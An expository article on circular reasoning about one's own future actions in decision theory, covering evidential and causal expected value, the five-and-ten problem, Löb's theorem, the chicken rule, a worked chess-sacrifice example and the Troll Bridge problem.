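# Circular reasoning about one's own future actions in decision theory

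## Judging an act by supposing that one does it

In decision theory, circular reasoning about one's own future actions begins when an agent treats an act it is considering as evidence of how well it reasons. For example, a chess player might see a winning move that looks reckless and wonder what making it would show about her reasoning. If only a reckless player would make such a move, and a reckless player would probably go on to lose, should she reject the move for that reason?

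Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and computer science, studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. The usual method is to suppose each available act in turn, estimate how well things would go, and take the act with the best estimate. This method is ambiguous because "suppose" has two readings. Under evidential supposition, the agent adds "I do this act" to its beliefs as if it had just learned it, and asks what else is then likely. Under causal supposition, it imagines the act changed while everything the act does not cause stays as it is. For example, learning that a man is carrying an umbrella is evidence of rain, but handing him an umbrella does not cause rain.

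The chess player's reasoning is an example of what one may call the disputed inference, in which an agent rejects an act because, if they did it, their later acts or their reasoning would probably be bad. Whether this is ordinary prudence or an error depends a good deal on which kind of supposition an agent ought to use.

### Two formulas for expected value

The expected value of an act is an average. List the outcomes it might have, multiply the worth of each (its utility, u) by its probability, and add up. Under evidential supposition the probabilities are conditional on the act. With P(o | a) for the probability of outcome o given the news that the agent does a:

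V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), summed over the outcomes o

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose V is highest. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, count it among the first methods in the literature and credit it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

Causal supposition needs one more ingredient, a list of background states. These are the ways things might stand that the agent does not know about and that its act does not cause. Calling them k:

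U(a) = Σ P(k) × (expected utility of a in k), summed over the states k

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest U. If one also computes V state by state, its formula differs from the one for U only in using P(k | a) instead of P(k). Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the only difference is that the act changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state in EDT but not in CDT.

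The Smoking Lesion is the standard case in which this matters. In the story, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes cancer and also makes people inclined to smoke. An agent who would enjoy smoking, and who does not know whether she has the lesion, must decide whether to smoke. Everitt and colleagues replace the lesion with a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats, since everyone knows that smoking does cause cancer, but their numbers also fit the original story. Smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10. Half of all people have the lesion, and exactly those people get cancer. Smokers make up 80% of the people with the lesion and 20% of the people without it.

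| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

By Bayes' rule, the news that she smokes raises the probability of the lesion from 0.5 to 0.8, and the news that she abstains lowers it to 0.2. So:

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

U(smoke) = 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4
U(abstain) = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

An EDT agent abstains and a CDT agent smokes. The causal gap of 1 is the pleasure of smoking, and it stays at 1 however common the lesion is, because smoking is better by 1 in both columns of the table. The evidential gap depends on the correlation between smoking and the lesion. With these stakes, an EDT agent abstains whenever the probability of the lesion is more than ten percentage points higher given smoking than given abstaining.

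The philosopher David Lewis complained that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Soares and Fallenstein agree, because abstaining gives the smoker better news about her health without improving it. An evidentialist can answer that an act that is more likely in some hidden states than in others carries information about those states, regardless of what causes what.

CDT also does badly in Newcomb's Problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or together with a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the closed box is equally likely beforehand to be full or empty, V is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, while U is $500,000 for one and $501,000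 for both. CDT agents therefore take both boxes, and usually leave with only $1,000. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one, so neither formula should be treated as the settled standard.

The chess player's worry resembles the Smoking Lesion, except that her hidden state is a fact about her own judgement and does its harm through moves she has yet to make.

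### When an agent can deduce what it will do

Unlike the smoker, a computer program that can read its own source code might know in advance what it will choose. A deterministic program will take exactly one of its options. If it can work out which one, then considering any other option means supposing something it knows to be false. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, and this is one of the first it discusses.

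Evidential supposition fails when an agent is certain that it will not do an act a. Probability theory defines P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given a, as P(o and a) divided by P(a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the usual condition that P(a) is not zero. For this agent P(a) is zero, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

The obvious fix is to have the agent give every act a positive probability, as Everitt and colleagues require of their model agents. V(a) is then well defined, but it may still be unreasonable. Soares and Fallenstein, and later Demski and Garrabrant, use the example of an agent that almost always takes one option and would take the other only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and damaged circuits reduce the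 agent's total by 100. Only damaged agents turn right, so V(right) = 10 − 100 = −90, while V(left) is about 5, and the agent goes left.

The agent is correct that right turns are correlated with damage. But the correlation exists only because an undamaged agent always goes left, and it always goes left because of this very calculation. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that if this reasoning is the agent's only ground for going left, the agent has made a mistake. Going left is self-consistent, meaning that it comes out best if the agent believes it is the kind of agent that goes left. But going right is self-consistent too. An agent that ordinarily turns right doesn't take turning right as evidence of damage, so its V(right) is about 10.

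Causal supposition avoids the division by zero because the agent weights each background state k by P(k), whichever act it is considering. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, the agent draws a diagram of causes, cuts the arrows that lead into its own act, sets the act, and follows the arrows that lead out. The difficult part is then drawing the diagram. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a computer contains many transistors and no single node marked "the agent's act", and that CDT does not specify where to cut.

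An agent can also reason by logic alone, without probabilities. A proof-based agent has its own source code and that of its surroundings. It searches for proofs of sentences such as "if I do a, the outcome is worth u" and takes the act for which it can prove the best outcome. Such agents are far from anything one would build, but with them one can use a single theorem of logic to explain exactly how self-knowledge spoils a decision.

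### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the agent will use it as its logic. A sentence is provable in PA if it is the last step of a finite chain in which each step is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so PA can also express claims about its own proofs. The symbol □P abbreviates one such claim, "PA proves P".

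It would be natural to expect PA to prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true") for every sentence P. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out except where the assurance is idle. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

The argument uses a sentence S that PA can prove equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that S is provable. Then PA also proves that S is provable, and from these two facts it proves P. So if S is provable, P is provable. Since we are assuming that PA proves □P → P, it follows that if S is provable, P is true. This conditional is equivalent to S, so PA has proved S. PA can therefore prove that S is provable, and so it proves P.

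Löb's theorem implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Since 0 = 1 is false, the sentence "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot rule out, using PA alone, that PA is inconsistent.

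### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant write this as two short programs, the world U and the agent A. U returns 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. A spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

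If the search runs long enough, the agent takes the five, even though ten is more. This has to do with how arithmetic treats "if". A sentence "if p, then q" counts as true whenever p is false, whatever q is. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then A, searching long enough, finds a proof on which five beats ten, and returns 5.
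3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, for want of anything to contradict it.
5. Hence if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the source code of A and U, so PA can go through them too, and it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an act has a bad outcome, which holds only because the agent will not take the act. The proof contains no error for the agent to find. Thinking longer does not help, because a longer search makes the agent more likely to find the proof. The agent also never sees the prediction fail, because it never takes the ten. Ordinary doubt about the situation does not help much either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten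 problem can still go through the same argument for the case in which it does.

The example is slightly contrived, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. An agent that accepts any proof about both outcomes and tries short proofs first will take the ten in this very simple world. But if U is replaced with a program that provably does the same thing in a more roundabout way, the legitimate proof becomes long while the spurious one stays short.

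*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines how much the mistake depends on such details. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the proposal that these proof-based agents model.) The agent in the paper looks for a separate proof about each act. The fatal argument then works only if the agent knows that its search would find any proof of "ten yields 0" before a proof that ten yields anything else. Without some such asymmetry, the agent could prove in the same way that it takes the ten, and PA would contradict itself. So some kinds of self-knowledge lead to the mistake, but not every agent that reasons about itself makes it.

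People do take the ten. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), a post by Demski and Garrabrant, Demski imagines someone who knows that she will take the ten and asks herself what would happen if she took the five. She might conclude that she would have to be blind. This absurd conclusion does no harm, because she still takes the ten. The agent in the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, takes the five, and its absurd beliefs are all about the ten.

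### The chicken rule

Spurious proofs require that the agent be able to prove that it will not take some act, and an agent can be designed so that it can never prove this. Vladimir Nesov came up with the idea, and Slepnev (2011) used it to design an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. It proceeds as follows.

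1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some act a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each act a number u such that PA proves "if the agent does a, the outcome is worth u".
3. Take the act with the highest u.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev described as playing chicken with the universe. Suppose this agent faces the two bills and PA proves the spurious sentence "if A returns 10, then U returns 0". PA also proves "if A returns 10, then U returns 10", which follows directly from the code of U. Together, these imply that A does not return 10. But once PA proves that, the first step makes A return 10, so PA has proved something false. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it therefore does not prove the spurious sentence. The first step is never triggered, and the agent finds the correct values and takes the ten.

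A commenter on *Decision Theory* thought all this unnecessary, since an agent that examines its algorithm and finds that it takes the ten can stop there. Nesov replied by asking about an agent that finds that it takes the five. That agent doesn't have to act on the finding. If it takes the ten instead, the situation in which it reached the finding turns out to have been impossible, and the agent loses nothing.

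The guarantee depends on PA being sound, which the agent cannot check from within PA. If there is any sentence that PA fails to prove, then PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. A consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the first step will never apply. An outside observer who trusts PA can therefore be sure that the agent will behave sensibly, but the agent cannot. The decision problem called Troll Bridge is built around this difference.

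An agent can get the same protection without a separate clause. Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that PA proves leads to the outcome being considered. If PA proved that this agent will not take some act, it would trivially follow that the act leads to the best outcome, and the agent would take it. This protection fails when the same procedure evaluates a different program. If a program always plays Low, PA proves that it never plays Medium, and the procedure may then identify Medium as that program's best option.

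Benson-Tilsen shows that, for a class of simple agents, something like the chicken rule is also necessary. His agents test the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order that they know. To guarantee the best available result whatever the true payoffs are, they must start with the highest possible payoff for every act, which works in the same way as the rule. He does not much like this conclusion, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge and it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the clause. Garrabrant, in the same comment thread as Nesov, points out a loophole. A theorem prover that does not draw every consequence of what it has proved might derive "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever deriving "I take the five", which would get past the check and still complete the Löb argument.

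The rule also works poorly with probabilities. The natural probabilistic version is to immediately take any act that has probability zero, but in one framework that Benson-Tilsen considers, this may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal. And the rule would not apply to a chess player who merely thinks she is unlikely to play the reckless-looking move, because she already gives it a small positive probability.

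## A good chess move rejected for what it says about the player

The worried chess player comes from the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski's post setting out the decision problem of that name. Demski gave the example in reply to a commenter who had defended the agent in that problem because its reasoning seems sane in plain English. He explained later in the thread that Troll Bridge may look artificial because the situation is designed to punish bad reasoning, but that in a game with many moves, a bad reasoner can punish itself through its own later choices.

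The queen is the most powerful piece in chess, and a player who loses it for nothing will usually lose the game. Occasionally a player can gain by giving the queen up on purpose, which chess players call a queen sacrifice. In Demski's example, a player can force checkmate in four moves by moving her queen into danger. She reasons as follows.

1. Putting the queen in danger would open the way to mate in four.
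2. Only poor players put their queens in danger.
3. A poor player would not manage to carry out a mate in four.
4. So if she makes the move, she will probably go wrong afterwards and lose the mate.
5. So she should not make the move.

She has rejected a winning move only because imagining that she makes it gives her a low opinion of herself. Nothing on the board changed while she was thinking, and she never found a fault in the calculation at step 1.

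### Demski's concession

Demski began with the principle that when one supposes an act in order to evaluate it, one should almost always, and possibly always, leave out the thought "I must be insane to do this." A player has to work out what a move leads to before knowing that it would be insane. A player who assumes insanity while working that out may end up avoiding the move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

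The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that a fairly weak player might have some evidence but no proof that the sacrifice forces mate. She would do well to remember that queen sacrifices usually fail. Demski agreed that a rule of thumb like this can outweigh a shaky calculation and may make her think the move is bad. But he found it much more questionable for her to expect to play worse in the imagined game where she makes the move, especially if her whole case against the move depends on that expectation.

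After further argument, including the point that a player's skill varies from day to day, Demski also conceded that expecting bad moves to follow a bad-looking move "makes perfect sense". If the reasoning in Troll Bridge is really analogous, it makes sense too.

Demski still maintained that the prediction is unreasonable if "the very reason why you think the action looks dumb" is that bad moves would probably follow it. A player in this position has not already judged the move to be one she makes on her bad days. She thinks the move is bad because it leads to a bad outcome, she expects the bad outcome because she would play badly afterwards, and she expects to play badly because the move is bad. Demski admitted that he had no natural setup that would lead to this reasoning. His point was that "it's a crazy way to reason rather than a natural one".

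The restated principle creates a problem for his own example. The player starts out believing that only poor players endanger their queens. If she learned this by watching other people's games, it is an earlier judgement of the kind the concession allows, and she can reasonably use it to make her gloomy forecast at step 4. She may still be wrong to decline the move, since she has seen the mate and knows that this is why she wants to move the queen, but her error would then be ignoring some of her evidence. For the reasoning to be circular, her belief that only poor players endanger their queens has to come from the same reasoning that it supports. This raises the question of whether such a case is possible.

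### A position with two self-consistent answers

We can construct such a case with a few invented numbers. Suppose a player is on form today with probability 0.9 and off form with probability 0.1, but she cannot tell which. We call her skilled if she is on form. She can sacrifice her queen or make a quiet move, and her chances of winning are as follows.

| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 0.95 | 0.10 |
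| Quiet move | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Unskilled players in this position sacrifice with probability 0.3, out of carelessness. Skilled players sacrifice with probability s. The crucial assumption is that skilled players know all of these figures and choose by comparing expected values under evidential supposition, so that comparison determines s.

Let a win be worth 1 and anything else 0, so that the expected value of a move is the probability of winning with it. By Bayes' rule, the news that a player has sacrificed makes the probability that she is skilled

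P(skilled | sacrifice) = 0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1 × 0.3)

and the expected value of the sacrifice is

V(sacrifice) = 0.95 × P(skilled | sacrifice) + 0.10 × P(unskilled | sacrifice)

V(quiet move) is 0.6 whatever s is, because skilled and unskilled players win equally often with it.

Suppose first that skilled players never sacrifice, so s = 0. Then anyone who sacrifices is unskilled, and V(sacrifice) is 0.10. This is below 0.6, so skilled players decline. Now suppose that they always sacrifice, so s = 1. Then P(skilled | sacrifice) is 0.9/0.93, or about 0.97, and V(sacrifice) is about 0.92. This is above 0.6, so skilled players sacrifice. Each assumption is therefore consistent with the choice it leads to.

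| s | Probability that a player who sacrifices is skilled | V(sacrifice) | Better move by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Quiet move |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.56 | Quiet move |
| 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.65 | Sacrifice |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.865 | Sacrifice |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | Sacrifice |

The tipping point lies between the second and third rows. The two moves are equally good when 0.1 + 0.85 × P(skilled | sacrifice) = 0.6, so P(skilled | sacrifice) must be 10/17, or about 0.59. This happens when s is 1/21, or about 0.048. A skilled player who sacrificed at exactly this rate would be consistent too, but unstable, because she would always sacrifice if she came to believe the rate was slightly higher and never sacrifice if she came to believe it was slightly lower.

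So two skilled players who agree about everything on the board can end up at opposite extremes. One first guesses that skilled players sacrifice 4% of the time, finds that the sacrifice is slightly worse than the quiet move, and declines it. If she then reflects that every skilled player can do the same calculation, she lowers her guess to zero, and the sacrifice now looks terrible. The other starts with 6% and by the same steps becomes confident that the sacrifice is excellent.

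Under causal supposition none of this happens. Whether the player is on form is a background state, so its probability stays at 0.9 whichever move she considers:

U(sacrifice) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

This number doesn't depend on s and is higher than 0.6, so a CDT player sacrifices. The two kinds of supposition give the same number when s = 0.3, because skilled and unskilled players are then equally likely to sacrifice and the move is no evidence of the player's skill.

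A CDT player can still doubt her abilities. If she had already blundered twice that morning and put her chance of being on form at 0.5, U(sacrifice) would fall to 0.525 and she would make the quiet move. But she cannot count the move she is considering as another blunder.

The EDT player who declines is right about how often sacrifices win. Suppose 1,000 players reach this position, 900 of them skilled, and all the skilled ones decline. Thirty of the 100 unskilled players sacrifice, and three of the thirty win. Sacrifices therefore win one time in ten, just as she believes, and more results of the same kind would only confirm her belief. Yet each skilled player wins 60% of the time when she could win 95% of the time by sacrificing. The results don't show this because no skilled player ever sacrifices.

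The circular case differs from the one that Demski conceded. Suppose that coaches train good players to dismiss any move that loses the queen, and that for this reason alone skilled players sacrifice 2% of the time. V(sacrifice) is then about 0.42, and an EDT player declines. This low rate comes from training and would be the same if nobody had ever calculated V. In the circular case, skilled players avoid the sacrifice because V is low, which is itself a result of their avoiding it.

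Even with the coaches in the story, U(sacrifice) remains 0.865 and a CDT player still sacrifices. So one can agree with Demski's opponent that the forecast of bad play is reasonable and still dispute whether the player should base her move on it.

My setup is not especially natural either. It needs skilled players who choose by asking what their choice would reveal, and who know that the others do the same, whereas real chess players mostly look at the board. But it shows that the loop can arise without an arithmetic error or a false belief.

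### Valid circles that support nothing

The circle in this example consists of two claims:

- D: skilled players decline the sacrifice.
- L: a player who sacrifices is less likely to win than one who makes the quiet move.

D implies L by Bayes' rule, and L implies D because skilled players choose the move with the higher expected value. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* mentions a usage in which "circular reasoning" means a case like this, where two or more arguments lead back to the start, while a single argument that assumes its own conclusion is called a *petitio principii*, or begging the question. It explains that an argument that begs the question can be logically valid and still not prove its conclusion, because the conclusion was already among the premises.

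Demski has since defended circular reasoning in general, in *Circular Reasoning* (2024). He starts from the fact that A implies A. A longer circle may contain a bad step, but then the fault is in that step, not the circle. His example is Bob, who believes in God on the authority of the Bible, and believes the Bible because an all-knowing and good God inspired it. Each belief would be a good reason for the other. The argument won't convince anyone who doubts both, but Bob may just be reporting what he thinks rather than trying to convince anyone.

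Demski goes further and claims that a valid circle is slight evidence for its conclusion. Suppose the Bible described its author as an all-knowing deceiver. Bob would then have trouble explaining why he believes it, which should lower his confidence. If finding such a conflict would lower his confidence, then looking for one and not finding it must raise his confidence a little. Otherwise he could expect checking to make him less confident, in which case he should already be less confident.

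The chess circle passes this test because D and L fit together. That is some reason to prefer the pair to a muddled combination, such as believing that skilled players decline to sacrifice and that sacrifices usually win. But it is no reason to prefer the pair to its opposite, that skilled players sacrifice and that sacrifices usually win, which also fits together. Demski accepts this limitation, writing that coherence rules out some sets of beliefs as irrational but doesn't determine which coherent set to adopt.

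His critics in the comments thought that a circular argument didn't provide even slight evidence. One argued that you can make a simple circular argument for any conclusion, and that since all such arguments have the same form, they must all provide the same amount of support, which must be zero. Another pointed out that people tend to offer the best argument they have, so hearing a circular one is weak evidence that the conclusion is false. By that reasoning, if the chess player's only objection to the sacrifice is circular, the move itself is probably sound.

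*When circular reasoning is logical evidence* traces the trouble to what it calls parody arguments, which keep the form of a circular argument but invert every step, reaching the opposite conclusion from the opposite premises. Its example is a universe in which time runs in a two-hour circle. A blue goo in it is made of tiny entities that live for at least an hour and a half and duplicate themselves every hour. If the goo fills space at one moment, it will still fill space an hour later, and so on round the circle back to the first moment. The same sort of argument shows that an empty universe would stay empty all the way round, so the circle does not establish that the universe is full of goo.

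Selim Berker explains why a parody is easy to find in *Coherentism via Graphs* (2015). He has reason to treat circular support fairly, since he is defending coherentism, the view that beliefs can be justified by supporting one another without resting on a foundation. Suppose that P supports Q, Q supports R, and R supports P, each by itself. Suppose also that whenever one claim supports another, the falsity of the second supports the falsity of the first. Then not-P supports not-R, not-R supports not-Q, and not-Q supports not-P, which forms another circle with the same structure. If the first circle justified its beliefs, the second would justify the opposite beliefs. Berker finds this objection forceful, because a source of justification ought at least to distinguish a set of claims from their negations.

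D and L fit this pattern. "If D then L" and "if L then D" together mean that D and L are either both true or both false. The player who declines and the player who sacrifices both accept this, along with every figure in the table of winning chances, so neither can use these points to show that the other is wrong.

### Circles with some outside support

Forbidding all circular support would rule out too much. *Circular Reasoning* goes through the old regress argument. If every belief needs a justification, and every justification rests on further beliefs, then the chain of reasons must either go on forever or return to where it started. The alternative is to let some beliefs go without justification, or to let something other than a belief justify them. Demski holds that some beliefs are more basic than others, but that even the basic ones remain open to question. An agent that asks whether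 it reasons well can hardly avoid circularity, since it has to use its reasoning to answer.

Demski also discusses an attempt by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, to distinguish good circular reasoning from bad. In Demski's reading, Yudkowsky accepts circular reasoning if it involves examining how one's own mind reaches its conclusions, and calls it a reflective loop. Demski doubts that Yudkowsky has specified the difference. The disputed inference gives a further reason for doubt, because the player who declines the sacrifice is also examining her own mind when she considers how reliable her thinking would be.

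Berker draws the line elsewhere. His objection applies to circles in which each belief fully supports the next. It doesn't apply when beliefs support one another only jointly. He describes three beliefs of which any two together support the third, and an ordinary chess player could easily have beliefs of this kind:

- My calculation shows a forced mate.
- I am calculating reliably today.
- There is a forced mate.

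If the player's calculation shows a mate and she is reliable, there probably is one. If it shows a mate and there is one, this is some evidence that she is reliable. If there is a mate and she is reliable, her calculation should show it. These three beliefs support one another in a circle, but their negations do not. If her calculation shows no mate and she is unreliable, it hardly follows that there is no mate.

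Berker would also include experiences in the structure. An experience can support a belief with the help of other beliefs, which gives the system some contact with the world without making the experience a foundation. For the chess player, the experience is seeing where the pieces stand. She can reason from the board to the quality of the move, and from that to the state of her play, so her conclusion depends on the board. This is the sort of inference that Demski conceded. In the circle of D and L, the board matters only through the winning chances, which are the same for the player who declines and the player who sacrifices.

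Another possible diagnosis is that the player counts the same evidence twice, which *Circular Reasoning* describes as the real danger of reasoning in a circle. Demski borrows an analogy from Judea Pearl, in which people count themselves by passing round a sheet of paper and each adding one to the number on it. This works unless the paper returns to someone who has already added one. Similarly, a little confidence in the Bible might raise Bob's confidence in God, which might raise his confidence in the Bible, and so on, although he has learned nothing new.

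The skilled player who began with a guess of 4% seems to be doing this. On the first pass she put the sacrifice at 0.56, slightly worse than the quiet move, and on the second she put it at 0.10, though she had learned nothing about chess in between. But unlike Bob's second pass, which makes him overconfident about something his confidence does not affect, hers gives the correct figure for a population in which skilled players reason as she does. She resolves to decline the sacrifice and expects other skilled players to do the same, and in that situation sacrifices really are a sign of poor form.

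So the circle about the sacrifice is partly self-fulfilling, unlike the one about God. Whether God exists doesn't depend on what Bob believes, and at most one of the two opposing circles about God has true conclusions. But D is true if all skilled players accept it and false if they all reject it. This is rather like choosing which side of the road to drive on, except that one answer is much better than the other. A skilled player wins with probability 0.95 if she belongs to the circle that sacrifices and 0.6 if she belongs to the circle that declines. She could use these probabilities to choose between the circles, but she would then be comparing two whole ways of playing, whereas V(sacrifice) at s = 0 is the value of one odd move by someone who otherwise declines.

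If skilled players always sacrifice, unskilled players cannot do so more often, so the sacrifice cannot be evidence of poor form. P(skilled | sacrifice) is then at least 0.9, the probability of skill before the move, and V(sacrifice) is at least 0.865, which equals U(sacrifice). In any game like this one, with a quiet move that is equally good for everyone, if the sacrifice is better under causal supposition, sacrificing is also self-consistent under evidential supposition. A player who declines the sacrifice because of the circle therefore always has a better circle available.

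An agent that reasons by proof may have no such choice. A commenter on Demski's defence of circular reasoning said that a truly vicious circle would be a rule that infers A from "A implies A", and that logic has no such rule. Löb's theorem comes surprisingly close, since it says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

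## Troll Bridge, where the inference becomes a proof

A skilled chess player who declined the sacrifice could have reached the opposite conclusion from a slightly different first guess. In Troll Bridge, the agent reasons from its own source code rather than from a guess, and proves that taking a certain action would show its reasoning to be broken and would end badly. The proof is valid, but it leads the agent to reject an action that would have turned out well.

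### A conjecture about short proofs

The problem began as a counterexample to an idea about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something false were true. At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scott Garrabrant suggested a way to filter out spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that PA has a short proof of "if φ, then ψ", and that any proof that φ is false would be much longer. Then the short proof cannot be relying on the falsity of φ, so perhaps ψ is what would happen if φ were true. The idea got the nickname "trolljecture".

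*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a case, found by Sam Eisenstat, in which the conjecture fails. An agent has two actions. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", and otherwise it takes action 2.

Nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that action 1 would pay 0:

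1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1.
2. By the agent's code, PA then proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".
3. PA can check that this proof exists, and it knows the agent's code. So PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that it gets 10.
4. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency.
5. Only an inconsistent PA could do that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So PA is inconsistent, and the agent gets 0.

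This argument is short, whereas PA has no proof of any length that the agent does not take action 1. If it had one, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10" would follow trivially, and the agent would take action 1 after all. By Garrabrant's test, then, the agent really would get 0 from action 1. By the same test, PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1, as though the agent's choice could affect arithmetic.

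Eisenstat points to step 2 of the proof in response to the possible objection that nobody has reliable intuitions about such a strange case. That step infers from the agent's action that the proof search that led to it succeeded, which is reasoning from an effect back to its cause. The inference is logically valid, but it is not how one works out what an action would bring about. In a causal diagram, one would cut the arrow from the proof search to the action before asking what follows. Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent of that cut.

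*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revives Garrabrant's idea and proposes to assume both that the agent takes action 1 and that PA is consistent. These assumptions contradict each other, so every statement follows from them, but some statements have shorter proofs than others. Proving "the agent receives 10" takes only a few lines of the agent's code, while proving "the agent receives 0" requires Gödel's theorem. Trusting the claim with the much shorter proof gives the intuitive answer. Eisenstat then found a counterexample to this version as well.

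### The troll and the bridge

Eisenstat's two programs are hard to remember and harder to search for, so Demski wrote the post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Eisenstat and presents them through a story. An agent wants to cross a river. It can wade through the stream, which is unpleasant but safe, or use a bridge. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The payoffs, U, are as follows.

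| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay off the bridge | 0 | 0 |

The simplest agent crosses if PA proves "if the agent crosses, U = 10" and otherwise stays off the bridge. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". Demski's proof uses Löb's theorem where Eisenstat's used Gödel's. For this agent it goes like this:

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
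2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By the agent's code, PA proves "if the agent crosses, U = 10".
4. PA has now proved that crossing would yield both −10 and 10. That is impossible, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. But PA can also check the proof mentioned in step 3 and conclude from the agent's code that the agent does cross.
6. PA has contradicted itself. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
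7. Drop the supposition made in step 2. What remains is "if the agent crosses, U = −10", which is B.
8. Drop the supposition made in step 1. What remains is "if PA proves B, then B".
9. PA can carry out steps 1 to 8 itself, since they rely only on the code of the agent and the troll. So PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

The agent can now be sure that crossing would make the bridge blow up. By steps 3 to 6, it could also find a proof that crossing yields 10 only if PA is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent doesn't cross, even though the bridge would have held.

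In the post, Demski makes the two suppositions in the opposite order. He first supposes that the agent crosses, then that PA proves B, and he applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this isn't generally valid, because "if A, then B" doesn't follow from "if A, then (□B → B)". Let A be the sentence □B → B. The premise is then trivially true, and the inference would yield (□B → B) → B for any B. If B is "0 = 1", then □B → B is the statement that PA is consistent, so PA would have proved that its own consistency implies 0 = 1, and hence that it is inconsistent. The commenter asked whether the proof could be repaired, and changing the order is enough. In the list above, the supposition that the agent crosses has been dropped by step 7, and Löb's theorem is applied only at step 9, when nothing is being supposed.

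B is not the kind of spurious proof that the chicken rule was designed to stop. The agent already has that protection, because if PA proved that it would not cross, "if the agent crosses, U = 10" would follow trivially and it would cross. So PA cannot prove that the agent will stay off the bridge, and B is not true merely because the agent never crosses. The only way PA leaves open for the agent to cross is for PA to be inconsistent. An inconsistent PA proves everything, including whatever the agent is looking for, so the agent would cross and the troll would punish it.

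The skilled chess player could reason in a good circle as well as a bad one, but here only the bad one is available. A good circle would use Löb's theorem to prove the sentence G, "if the agent crosses, U = 10". Suppose that PA proves G and that the agent crosses. Concluding that U = 10 requires knowing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. So PA does not prove □G → G, and Löb's theorem does not apply. The argument for B avoids this problem because if PA is inconsistent, the bridge blows up and B still holds.

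Demski's own agent is slightly more complex. It looks for every proof that an act yields a particular payoff, then takes the act with the highest provable payoff. If this agent crosses, PA must have proved that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0. Either result contradicts B, and the rest of the proof is much the same.

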